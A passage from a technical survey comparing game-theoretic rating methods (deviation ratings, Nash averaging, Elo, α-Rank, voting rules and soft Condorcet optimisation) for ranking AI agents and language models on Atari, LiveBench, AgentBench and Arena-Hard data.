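
The payoff rating also uses one tolerance for all players, so the mediator's distribution changes in the last two columns. The payoff ratings keep their order here only because the pair always stays together.

Converting the payoffs to standard form would make deviation ratings independent of each player's units, but copying a strategy might then change the ratings. A copy changes the number that the standard form divides by, and if the factor differs between players, their relative scales change too.

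A different divisor avoids this. An evaluator could divide each player's payoffs by the largest gain that player could ever make by switching strategy, whatever the others do. This number is 3 for both concertgoers. Offsets and copies don't affect it, and it scales with the payoffs. The resulting ratings would therefore be invariant to copies and to every positive affine change. (A player whose own choice never affects their payoff needs no rescaling.)

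### Do deviation ratings equal Nash averages in zero-sum games?

*Deviation Ratings* states that in two-player zero-sum games its ratings equal Nash averages minus the player's equilibrium payoff, which is a constant. The proof treats the Nash and coarse correlated equilibria as the same set and the choice among them as unimportant.

The two sets can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a mediator could tell both players to make the same move, choosing each move a third of the time. Neither player gains by committing to a fixed move, but the choices aren't independent, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. The proof still holds, because deviation gains in a zero-sum game depend only on the opponent's overall frequencies and the value of the game, and those frequencies always form a Nash equilibrium mix.

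The choice among equilibria does matter. Suppose agent A scores 0 on both of two tasks, and agent B scores −1 on task 1 and −2 on task 2:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Nash average | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

The player who picks agents always chooses A, so any mix of tasks is an equilibrium mix. Nash averaging gives the tasks equal weight. The deviation rating makes the gain from switching to B as low as possible, which puts all the weight on task 2. The gap between A and B is therefore 1.5 under Nash averaging and 2 under the deviation rating, so adding a constant to one set of ratings cannot make it match the other.

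The order can also change. If we lower B's score on task 2 to −3 and add agent C, which scores −2 on task 1 and −2.5 on task 2, the Nash averages are −2 for B and −2.25 for C, so B ranks second. For the deviation ratings, the linear program minimizes the higher of the two gains, again by using only task 2. This gives C a rating of −2.5 and B a rating of −3, so C ranks second.

The claim is correct if the zero-sum game has only one Nash equilibrium, since both methods must then use the same opposing frequencies. It also holds for the top-rated strategies in every zero-sum game. When there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the most even one, while deviation ratings use the one in which switching to an outside strategy reduces a player's payoff the most.

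### A game between two models and a prompt

Liu and colleagues rate language models in a three-player game called king-of-the-hill. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the king and the rebel, each pick a model. A judge compares the two models' answers and gives the king a score between −1 and 1, positive if the judge prefers the king's model. The prompt player receives the absolute value of that score and so prefers prompts that separate the models.

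The rebel receives minus the king's score, unless both choose the same model, in which case the rebel receives −1. Without this penalty, both could settle on the same model, and the prompt player would then earn 0 from every prompt and have no reason to prefer one prompt over another. The published ranking uses the king's ratings, each of which is a deviation gain, as in *Deviation Ratings*.

This game has a severe equilibrium selection problem. With 17 models and 500 prompts, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which nobody randomises. Each combines one of five pairs of a prompt and a king's model with one of the 16 other models for the rebel. If the king's model wins decisively against every other model on a prompt, the king and the prompt player have their highest possible payoff, and the rebel gets −1 whatever they choose. A ranking based on such an equilibrium would depend on a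 single prompt. The king's choice also varies across the equilibria, among three different models.

Liu and colleagues offer two ways to select one equilibrium. Both begin with the target mix described earlier, $t_i$, which gives every group of exact copies the same total weight. One way follows the path of adjusted logit equilibria,

$$x_i(a_i) \;\propto\; t_i(a_i)\,e^{u_i(a_i,\,x_{-i})/\tau},$$

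as the temperature, $\tau$, falls. Copies of a strategy have equal payoffs, so their combined probability depends on their combined target weight and not on how many there are. Adding copies therefore leaves the path unchanged in every respect that affects the ratings. In the game of chicken, this method selects the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise, with or without a second copy of "straight".

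Following the path exactly would be too slow, so the program starts at a temperature of 1 and lowers it in steps of 5% until it is 0.01 or less. At each step, it adjusts the mixes to reduce the players' gains from deviating in a game that penalises distance from the target. It stops early if no player can gain more than 0.001 in the original game.

To test the result, Liu and colleagues computed another 127 equilibria in which players randomise, each with different ratings. They then modelled the players as uncertain about which of the 128 equilibria the others would follow, and repeatedly updated the players' beliefs. The selected equilibrium gave the players the highest total payoff when they failed to coordinate. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of risk dominance, but Zhang and Hofbauer's result means that other games may turn out differently.

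The path is sensitive to unequal payoff scales in the same way as the ordinary logit path. All three payoffs come from the same judgements, but setting the prompt player's payoff equal to the size of the king's score, rather than twice that, is still a choice of scale.

Their other method selects the coarse correlated equilibrium closest to the target in relative entropy. This is a convex problem with one solution, and it avoids the difficulty with scales. Rescaling one player's payoffs doesn't change the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and the target stays the same as long as only exact copies count as similar. In the concert game, the first player's ratings are 0 for Bach and −0.33 for Stravinsky. Doubling that player's payoffs doubles both ratings and leaves the second player's unchanged.

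The ratings are deviation gains, so offsets can't reorder them either. If this version recognises exact copies and treats everything else as distinct, its rankings therefore don't change when strategies are copied or when each player's payoffs undergo a separate positive affine change. The similarity measure that Liu and colleagues use in practice depends on the units of payoff, so the guarantee is only approximate there.

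Each of these methods needs a payoff for every combination of strategies. With 17 models there are 136 pairs, and Liu and colleagues collected eight judgements per pair on each of the 500 prompts, or 544,000 in all. Public arenas usually compare only two models on each prompt, so *Deviation Ratings* uses a benchmark on which every model attempted every task.

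## How do Elo, α-Rank and voting methods differ from Nash averaging?

Elo predicts winners from one skill number per agent, α-Rank measures how often each strategy would appear in a model of evolution, and voting methods combine the rankings that individual tasks produce. These methods and Nash averaging all differ in which changes to the data can alter their results. Voting, for example, works without a common unit across tasks, but it ignores the size of each win and counts a repeated task twice.

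### Elo and the assumption of a single skill

Elo gives each agent $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

After each game, agent $i$'s rating changes by $K(S-\hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the opposite amount. With $K=32$, an agent rated 1600 has a predicted 76% chance of beating one rated 1400, so it gains 7.7 points by winning and loses 24.3 by losing. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula for $\hat p_{ij}$ but fits the ratings to all the results at once.

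Under this formula, the log-odds of a win are proportional to the difference between two ratings. Going round any three agents, the differences cancel, so the log-odds must satisfy

$$A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki} = 0.$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if this holds for every three agents. For the three Go programs (counting the perfect record as 99%), the sum is 0.85 + 4.60 + 0.41 = 5.86. No set of ratings could even predict all three winners, because each program would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo to eight Go programs, including these three:

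| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose as a repair, gets all three right. Its simplest form gives each agent two extra numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and predicts log-odds of

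$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign, so the two agents' predicted chances still add up to 1. With $(x_i, y_i)$ as coordinates, rock, paper and scissors can sit at equal distances around a circle. Each then beats one neighbour and loses to the other by the same margin, even though all three have the same $r_i$.

The repair improves predictions more than rankings. Marris and colleagues point out that it gives each agent a list of numbers instead of a single rating. Ranking by $r_i$ alone would ignore the cycles again. Lanctot and colleagues also note that copies of an agent can still distort the results.

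Elo's own ranking is closely related to the plain average. Balduzzi and colleagues show that when every pair of agents counts equally, the fitted ratings make each agent's total predicted win rate equal its total actual win rate:

$$\sum_j \hat p_{ij} = \sum_j p_{ij}.$$

The left side is higher for agents with higher ratings, so Elo ranks agents in the same order as their average win rates and therefore has the same problem with copies.

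Copies also make Elo's predictions less accurate when there is no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues consider three agents where A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Fitted to one copy of each, Elo gives A about a 78% chance against C. With ten copies of B, they report that this falls to 63%, because the ratings are now fitted mostly to the close matches against B.

The shape of Elo's curve is a modelling choice too. In *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, Bodwin and Zhang (2022) describe Jeff Sonas's analysis of chess results, which found that a straight line that flattens out at a rating gap of 400 points fitted games among highly rated players as well as Elo's curve did. Elo's curve fitted better once weaker players were included. Bodwin and Zhang also show that players can sometimes gain rating points by choosing their opponents. An underrated player's expected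 gain is largest against a correctly rated opponent whose rating is halfway between the player's current rating and true strength.

### α-Rank: how long would a strategy survive?

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, object to using Nash equilibria at all, because equilibria are hard to compute and choose between outside zero-sum games, and because players who learn or evolve often cycle without ever reaching one. Their method instead measures how often a simple evolutionary process would visit each combination of strategies.

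In α-Rank, each player has a separate population of $m$ individuals, and everyone in a population uses the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches to a random new strategy. Individuals then compare payoffs and tend to copy whoever does better, until the new strategy has either taken over its population or died out. The deviation gain $\Delta$ is the new strategy's payoff minus the old one's, with the other populations unchanged.

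While both strategies are present, the number of individuals using the new one is $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. The chance of a takeover is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\Delta}+\dots+e^{-(m-1)\alpha\Delta}} = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$. These chances determine how the process moves between combinations of strategies. As long as $\alpha$ is finite, it can get from any combination to any other, so there is a unique stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends at each combination in the long run. α-Rank orders strategies by that share. The computation takes time polynomial in the number of combinations, for any number of players.

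An offset that depends only on the opponents' strategies cancels out of $\Delta$. Multiplying the payoffs does not cancel, because it has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$. The three Go programs show what this can do. When agents play one another, α-Rank can use a single population, and $\Delta$ is then the new program's win rate against the old one minus the old one's win rate against the new. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $m=50$, the shares are:

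| | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates as fractions | 34.6% | 36.3% | 29.1% |
| Win rates as percentages | 54.4% | 29.9% | 15.6% |
| Limit as $\alpha$ grows | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Changing payoffs from fractions to percentages makes α-Rank put the value version first instead of the policy version. When payoffs are small relative to $1/\alpha$, the order matches that of the plain average. With percentages, the order depends mostly on how easily each program can be replaced. Zen beats the value version only narrowly, so when it appears in a population of value versions, it takes over just 18% of the time. The value version replaces the policy version 33% of the time, and the policy version replaces Zen 63% of the time.

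As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every beneficial switch succeeds and every harmful one fails. Only the order of a player's payoffs then matters, so applying the same increasing function to all of them has no effect. But the process may get stuck. In the concert game, two people who are both hearing Bach, or both hearing Stravinsky, would never switch, so the long-run shares would depend on where the process started.

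Evaluators therefore approximate the limit. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest increasing $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing, while *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) describes using the largest value at which all combinations remain numerically connected. Either rule largely removes the effect of a common payoff scale, since doubling the payoffs halves the $\alpha$ it selects. Rowland and colleagues also mention starting from the infinite limit and perturbing it slightly. If every harmful switch gets the same tiny probability, the ranking still depends only on the order of the payoffs.

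The choice between these approximations matters when players' scales differ. In the concert game, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=50$, the process spends half its time at each concert. If the first person's payoffs are doubled, it spends about 99% of its time at the Stravinsky concert, even though the first person prefers Bach. This happens because the second person loses 2 by leaving the Bach concert, while either person would lose at least 3 by leaving the Stravinsky concert. The order-only version spends half its time at each concert with or without the doubling.

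The single-population version is also not protected against offsets, because its $\Delta$ compares payoffs against two different opponents. Suppose every Go program gets a bonus of 1 whenever it faces Zen. The bonus gives no advantage to switching programs, so the Nash-average ranking stays the same. But the value version now gets a higher payoff against Zen than Zen gets against it, and in the limit the value version's share rises from a third to 100%.

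Using only the order of payoffs still leaves the result dependent on the units of each task's scores. Suppose agent J scores 3 and 1 on two tasks, and agent K scores 1 and 2. The order-only version gives them equal shares. Multiplying the task 2 scores by 4 gives J the whole share, and dividing them by 4 gives K the whole share, as in Nash averaging, because the task player still compares scores on different tasks.

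Copying an agent or task can also change α-Rank's ratings. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the population spends a third of its time on each agent. Adding a copy of C lowers A's share to 20% and raises B's to 40%, with 20% for each version of C. A disappears sooner because two strategies can now replace it. Copying task 2 for J and K raises K's share from 1/2 to 4/7.

### Tasks as voters

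Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, then combining the rankings with a voting rule. They illustrate this with a pentathlon between three competitors. One event ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them A, C, B; two rank them C, A, B; and the last ranks them B, C, A.

Different rules give different winners. The Borda count, which awards 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place in each event, gives A and C 6 points each and B 3. Elo also ties A and C if every comparison within an event counts as a game, because each wins 6 of its 10 comparisons. But C is a Condorcet winner, since it ranks above A in three of the five events and above B in three. Rules that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists therefore put C first.

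Applying an increasing function to one task's scores leaves that task's vote unchanged, and each task can have a different function. An evaluator can replace seconds with minutes or raw scores with their logarithms and get the same result. The evaluator also decides how much each task counts by giving it more or fewer votes.

The drawback is that votes don't record the margins between scores. In the earlier table of three agents and three tasks, agent C scores 99 on task 3, ahead of B's 85 and A's 76. If C had scored 86, every vote would be the same, although C's plain average would fall from 84 to 79.7. Even a lead well within measurement error counts as a full vote.

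Copying a task changes the result by design, because it adds a voter. In that table, A beats each rival by two tasks to one. One copy of task 3 makes every comparison a tie, and a second copy makes C the winner. Lanctot and colleagues defend this because evaluators could not mark some tasks as more important if the method ignored copies.

No deterministic voting rule has every desirable property, because none can both choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one and satisfy population consistency. Population consistency means that if a rule picks the same winner for two separate groups of tasks, it also picks that winner for the combined group.

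### The same equilibrium, computed from votes

Maximal lotteries satisfy both requirements by returning probabilities instead of a single winner. Kreweras described the method in 1965 and Fishburn studied it in 1984, long before Nash averaging. Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of tasks that rank agent $i$ above agent $j$, and let $M_{ij} = N_{ij} - N_{ji}$ be the margin. A lottery $p$ is maximal if no other lottery $q$ beats it on average:

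$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i M_{ij} q_j \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } q.$$

It is enough to check this when $q$ puts all its probability on one agent. Since $M_{ji} = -M_{ij}$, the condition becomes

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j \le 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is the condition for an equilibrium mix in Nash averaging, with vote margins in place of log-odds.

The link is even closer when agents play one another and each game counts as a vote. If every pair plays $n$ games without draws, then $M_{ij} = n(P_{ij}-P_{ji}) = 2n(P_{ij}-\tfrac12)$. Every margin is the same positive multiple of $P_{ij}-\tfrac12$, so the two methods have the same equilibria. They can differ if Nash averaging uses log-odds, or if some pairs play more often than others, because a pair that plays ten times as many games has ten times the margin at the same win rate.

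Nash averaging rates agents by their expected payoffs against the equilibrium, while maximal lotteries treat the equilibrium probabilities as the result. In the pentathlon, the only maximal lottery always chooses C. Rating A and B by their expected margins against C would tie them at −1, although A beats B in four of the five events.

Lanctot and colleagues obtain a full ranking by removing the winners and solving the game again for the remaining agents, which gives the order C, A, B. They suggest that Nash averaging could be repeated in the same way. Within each round, they order the agents by probability, but an agent's probability can depend heavily on matches between its rivals, as it did for the Go programs.

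Voting also makes some games with many players manageable. Lanctot and colleagues analyse 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy among 52,958 people. A full payoff table would have more than $10^{33}$ combinations of players. They instead treat each game as a vote that ranks its seven players. The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an agent beats by majority, predicted the results of unseen games better than Elo did.

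### Soft Condorcet optimisation

The Kemeny-Young rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with the votes on the fewest pairs. Finding it exactly is impractical for large groups. Even 16 agents have about $2.1\times10^{13}$ possible rankings. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each agent a rating $\theta$ within a fixed range. Each time a vote ranks $a$ above $b$, the penalty is

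$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the vote and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. A small $\tau$ makes the change from 0 to 1 more abrupt. Elo's penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit, so a few surprising results can affect Elo ratings more than these.

A short calculation shows why a Condorcet winner $c$ always gets the highest possible rating. Write $s_j$ for the penalty when a vote ranks $c$ above agent $j$. The penalty for a vote the other way is $1-s_j$, so the total for this pair is

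$$N_{cj}\,s_j + N_{jc}\,(1-s_j) = N_{jc} + M_{cj}\,s_j.$$

Every margin $M_{cj}$ is positive, and raising $\theta_c$ lowers every $s_j$. The best rating for $c$ is therefore the top of the range.

On 865 sets of votes from a public archive, the resulting rankings differed from the best possible ranking on an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the type of data. In a simulated tournament, the method recovered the true ranking better than competing methods when at least 59% of the data were missing.

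Adding a copy of an agent can change a Kemeny-Young ranking, and therefore also this approximation when $\tau$ is small. Suppose five tasks rank three agents A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 3. The Kemeny-Young ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts only the smallest majority, C's over A. With a copy of C added, that ranking contradicts two majorities of 3, for a total of 6. Ranking B first, then both copies of C, then A contradicts only A's majority of 5 over B, so A falls from first to last.

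*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses α-Rank to rank candidate algorithms within each game, then combines the rankings with soft Condorcet optimisation, a voting method that treats each game as a voter. The games don't need a common payoff unit, but a copied candidate could still affect the result at either stage.

### The methods compared

In the table below, "proved" means that the change never alters the ranking or that the method always has the property. "Refuted" means there is a counterexample, and "conditional" means the answer depends on the data or the version of the method. For Elo and the voting methods, the first four rows refer to raw scores, before anyone counts wins or votes.

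Offsets don't change Elo or voting rankings when the opponents are tasks. When the opponents are agents, a bonus for facing a particular one could change who counts as the winner of a match. Offsets don't change α-Rank's ranking if each player has a separate population. Copies don't change the Nash averaging ranking if the original equilibrium is unique. In a maximal lottery, a group of copies can receive the same total weight as the original agent, but splitting that weight among them can change a ranking by weight. Ranking by weight can also give different ranks to agents in a cycle.

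With more than two players, Nash averaging needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium, while Elo and the voting methods need each game to produce a ranking of its participants.

| | Nash averaging | Elo | α-Rank, fixed α | α-Rank, order only | Maximal lotteries | Soft Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positive affine change to all payoffs | Proved | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Proved |
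| Opponent-dependent offset | Proved | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Rescaling one task | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Proved |
| Same increasing function for all payoffs | Refuted | Proved | Refuted | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Copying an agent | Conditional | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Conditional | Refuted |
| Copying a task | Conditional | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
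| Three agents in a cycle always tie | Proved | Refuted | Refuted | Proved | Conditional | Refuted |
| Works with more than two players | Conditional | Conditional | Proved | Proved | Conditional | Conditional |

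## What have these ratings shown about AI agents and language models?

Equilibrium ratings have mostly put several agents in a tie for first, because each does well at something the others do badly. In a 2018 ranking on Atari games, a human player was among those tied for first. When researchers ranked 17 language models in 2025, the equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, but adding copies of prompts couldn't change the equilibrium ranking. The main objection to these results is that a handful of difficult or unusual tasks can decide them.

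### Humans and agents on Atari

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 players on 54 Atari games. Many were learning agents, such as DQN, a 2015 program that learned the games from screen images, and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. The players also included a human, a program that pressed buttons at random and one that did nothing.

The human tied for first with every other player in the equilibrium's support. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that agents had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari. In their view, agents had appeared to do so under plain averages because the benchmark has many games that suit agents and few that test specifically human skills.

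They solved the game with a linear program, which doesn't necessarily return the maximum-entropy equilibrium. This can't have affected the human's tie for first, because the human had positive weight in the equilibrium the program found. Equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so that mix of players is also an equilibrium mix against the maximum-entropy task weights, and everyone in it still has the top rating. The ratings of players with no weight in the mix could have been different.

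The tie is a weaker result than it sounds. Suppose an agent scores 1 on 53 of 54 games and 0 on the last, a human scores 0.2 on the 53 and 1 on the last, and a random player scores 0 on everything. The plain averages are 0.98 for the agent and 0.21 for the human. Nash averaging puts 4/9 of the weight on the last game, which gives both a rating of 5/9. The tie shows that the agent has a serious weakness the human doesn't share, but it gives little information about the other 53 games.

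Later agents lacked many of these weaknesses. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first to score above the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari suite. *Deviation Ratings* repeated the Atari analysis for 20 players, including Agent57, MuZero (which plans ahead using a learned model of the game) and R2D2 (which has a memory).

The human now ranks 18th by plain average, ahead of only DQN and random play. It rises to seventh under deviation ratings in a three-player game, where two players pick agents and the third picks a game that separates them. Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tie for first under these ratings. Agent57 does well on Pitfall, MuZero on Asteroids and Beam Rider, and the R2D2 version on Solaris.

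The human's scores vary widely between games. On a scale where the worst player gets 0 and the best gets 1, the human gets 0.98 on Skiing, where MuZero gets 0.001. On Ms. Pac-Man, the human gets 0.027 and MuZero gets 1. *Deviation Ratings* suggests that averaging obscures the human's strengths because many of the games reward fast reflexes.

### Do a few hard tasks decide everything?

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging ignores most of the data, because an imaginary opponent picks the tasks on which the agents do worst. They took scores for eight agents on 54 Atari games, then added a human and a random player:

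| | Eight agents | With the human and random player |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | Rainbow, distributional DQN, dueling DQN, A3C | Rainbow, distributional DQN, human, A3C |
| Shared rating | 0.389 | 0.425 |
| Games with weight | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Only Breakout has weight in both cases. Part of the change may come from the normalisation, which uses the lowest and highest scores in the table. The eight agents score very little on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration. Once the human's much higher score sets the top of the scale, the agents' normalised scores are all close to 0, which makes the game look hard.

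Lanctot and colleagues also used nine voting rules to combine the game-by-game rankings. Rainbow came first among the eight agents under all nine rules, and it beat each rival on a majority of games. Adding the human and the random player hardly changed the order of the original eight.

Nash averaging ties Rainbow with A3C, which seven of the nine rules rank fourth or fifth. The other agents are all variants of DQN, while A3C learns differently and comes first on many games. Such unusual strengths raise an agent's rating at equilibrium, because a player who picks only similar agents is vulnerable to the games they all play badly.

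The same objection applies to language models. AgentBench tests models as agents in eight environments, including an operating system, a database and an online shop. In its 2023 results for 25 models, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. Nash averaging gave web shopping 86.5% of the weight, household tasks the other 13.5%, and the remaining six tasks nothing. Under these weights, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first at 0.889.

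GPT-4's normalised score on household tasks was 1, so its score on web shopping works out from these figures at about 0.87. A shortfall of 0.13 on one task was thus enough to cancel its lead everywhere else. Lanctot and colleagues' repeated version of maximal lotteries ranked GPT-4 first, Claude second and GPT-3.5 Turbo third, which was surely the more useful result for someone choosing a general assistant in 2023.

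There is still a case for adversarial weights. Developers tend to build and keep benchmarks on which their methods make progress, so an average can count one skill many times and hide a complete failure at another. Evaluators have good reason to look for such failures if users will eventually bring tasks of every kind. Adversarial weights also stop anyone from raising an agent's rating by adding easy tasks.

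But the equilibrium's guarantee holds for the mix of agents, not for each agent in it. In the example with 54 games, someone who picks the agent 4/9 of the time and the human 5/9 of the time can expect 5/9 on every game. The agent alone has the same rating but scores 0 on the last game. An evaluator who wants to know how badly a single agent can fail should report its lowest score.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged several of these problems in 2018. They warned that the agents in the table determine which tasks matter, so the method can't distinguish between tasks whose differences don't affect those agents. They therefore recommended using a diverse set of agents and tasks. They also called Nash "a harsh master", noting that the user gives up control of the weights and may have good reason to disagree with them.

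### A football season

A tie in these ratings can depend on little data. In Marris and colleagues' analysis of the 2018/19 Premier League, a weak cycle lifted Leicester and Crystal Palace from mid-table into a tie for first with Manchester City, the champions.

Each pair of clubs meets only twice a season, so a single upset can leave their record even. Manchester City lost four league matches that year, one each to Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle, and won the return match each time. If City had also won those four of the season's 380 matches, it would have had a winning record against every other club and taken all the weight in the equilibrium, instead of tying with the mid-table clubs.

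Marris and colleagues also rated the clubs in a three-player game. One player picks the home club, another picks the away club, and the third picks "home" or "away" and scores if that club wins. They set the tolerance to one tenth of the value that would produce a plain average. "Home" got the higher rating, as expected, and Leicester and Crystal Palace were again among the top-rated clubs, this time for their away results.

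The same method can track agents during training. Marris and colleagues trained eight types of agent together in Sheriff, a bargaining game, and in a three-player version of the card game Goofspiel. The equilibrium ratings of several agents converged when their strategies formed a cycle that average payoffs did not reveal.

### Four language models tie on LiveBench

*Deviation Ratings* also describes judging language models on their hardest tasks as unsatisfying. It instead rates them with the same three-player game used for Atari, based on August 2024 scores on the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark.

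Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical ratings in this game. Under deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the example shows how individual tasks contribute to a rating.

Let $\sigma^*$ be the equilibrium distribution that a mediator uses to recommend two models, $m_A$ and $m_B$, and a task, $t$. If the first player always used model $m$ instead, task $t$ would contribute

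$$c(m,t) = \sum_{m_A,\,m_B} \sigma^*(m_A,m_B,t)\,\big[G_A(m,m_B,t) - G_A(m_A,m_B,t)\big]$$

to the rating of $m$. The payoff $G_A$ is the first model's score on the task minus the second's. The second model's score cancels, which leaves

$$c(m,t) = \sum_{m_A} \sigma^*(m_A,t)\,\big[T(m,t) - T(m_A,t)\big],$$

where $T(m,t)$ is the score of model $m$ on task $t$. Suppose the mediator picks a task 25% of the time, and the models it recommends to the first player on that task average 60. A model that scores 50 there loses 2.5 points of rating, and one that scores 64 gains 1 point. The contributions from all the tasks add up to the model's rating.

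In the LiveBench data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at generating code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising, GPT-4o at the word-grouping puzzle Connections, and Llama in a category labelled "other". *Deviation Ratings* argues that if no model is best at everything, evaluators need further assumptions to justify an order among models with different strengths. A model that was best on every task would still rank first.

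Many users can supply those assumptions. Someone who wants a model to write code has a reason to prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this data, whatever its overall rating. The breakdown by task is more useful to that person than the tie, but less certain, because several distributions $\sigma^*$ can produce the same ratings and may divide them differently among the tasks.

### What happens when developers chase a rating?

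A leaderboard also influences which models developers build next. Liu and colleagues simulated this process with imaginary models and prompts. Each model has a level in each of several independent skills, and each prompt gives the skills weights that add up to 1. A model's score against another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences between their skill levels.

In each round of the simulation, a developer adds random improvements to a model until it ranks first. The prompts stay fixed in one version, while in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. Under Elo, the best prompt is the one that separates the models most on average, and under equilibrium ratings it is the one with the highest rating.

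Over 32 trials, models that chased Elo became steadily more specialised, and adding prompts made this worse. Averaging over prompts explains why. If $\bar p$ is the average prompt and $\bar m$ the average model, model $m$ has an average score of

$$\bar p \cdot (m - \bar m).$$

Suppose the average prompt weights three skills at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Improving the first skill by one point always adds 0.4 to a model's rating, while a point in either of the others adds only 0.3. A developer who wants the highest rating should therefore keep improving the first skill, however good the model already is at it.

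Equilibrium ratings kept the skills more balanced. Once the leading models are all strong in the first skill, prompts that test it no longer separate them, so the prompt player moves to another skill and developers then have to improve that one.

Liu and colleagues measured balance by the entropy of the skills, which is highest when they are all equal. Balance is a reasonable goal for a general assistant, but a less balanced model can be better for most users if they mostly need one skill. The simulation also assumes that developers care only about the rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat the real development of language models under a different leaderboard to check the result.

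*Deviation Ratings* describes a similar test with strategies for two small games. Each player starts with eight random strategies. The program rates them, replaces the worst quarter with new random ones, and repeats. To measure progress, it finds an equilibrium among the players' current strategies and calculates how much they could gain by switching to any strategy in the full game.

In three-player Kuhn poker, a zero-sum game, this gain fell whether the program selected strategies by plain average or by deviation rating. In Sheriff, where the players' interests partly coincide, it fell only when the program used deviation ratings. This test somewhat favours deviation ratings because it measures success by the same kind of gain that they use. The average payoff of the strategies fell by a similar amount under both methods.

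### A ranking that repeated prompts can't change

Liu and colleagues also ranked 17 real language models on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set chosen to separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times, four in each order, in case the order affected its judgments. The ratings came from the king-of-the-hill game described earlier.

The equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, though a few models moved one or two places. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first. The Nash equilibrium ratings separated the top three models, while the coarse correlated equilibrium ratings tied Gemini 1.5 Pro with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

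Liu and colleagues then tried to lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank by adding copies of prompts on which it did badly. They chose each prompt with a probability proportional to $e^{-10\bar u}$, where $\bar u$ is the model's average score on that prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt on which the model scored 0.1 lower was 2.7 times as likely to be copied. When 250 copies had been added, making up a third of all the prompts, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in both equilibrium rankings even with 500 copies.

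This protection depends on how the method selects an equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues used Shannon entropy instead of affinity entropy, the copies changed the rankings. They also tested near-copies, whose payoffs differed from the originals' by up to 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover near-copies, but the rankings changed only gradually, even with 1,000 of them.

The experiment shows that the method is robust to repeated prompts. It doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and language models tend to prefer their own answers. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ranking as an objective assessment. Removing duplicate prompts can't correct a judge's bias, which affects the payoffs on every prompt.

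A breakdown of the ratings by opponent also showed, oddly, that each of the top three models gained most from comparisons with other models in its own family, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may choose which models to release by comparing them with their own earlier or smaller ones. Comparisons with Mistral and Llama models, whose weights are public, lowered the ratings of all three top models.

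Only a small share of the prompts much affected the model ratings, as in the Atari and AgentBench results. In this game, however, the influential prompts are those that separate the strongest models, which are not necessarily the ones on which every model does worst.

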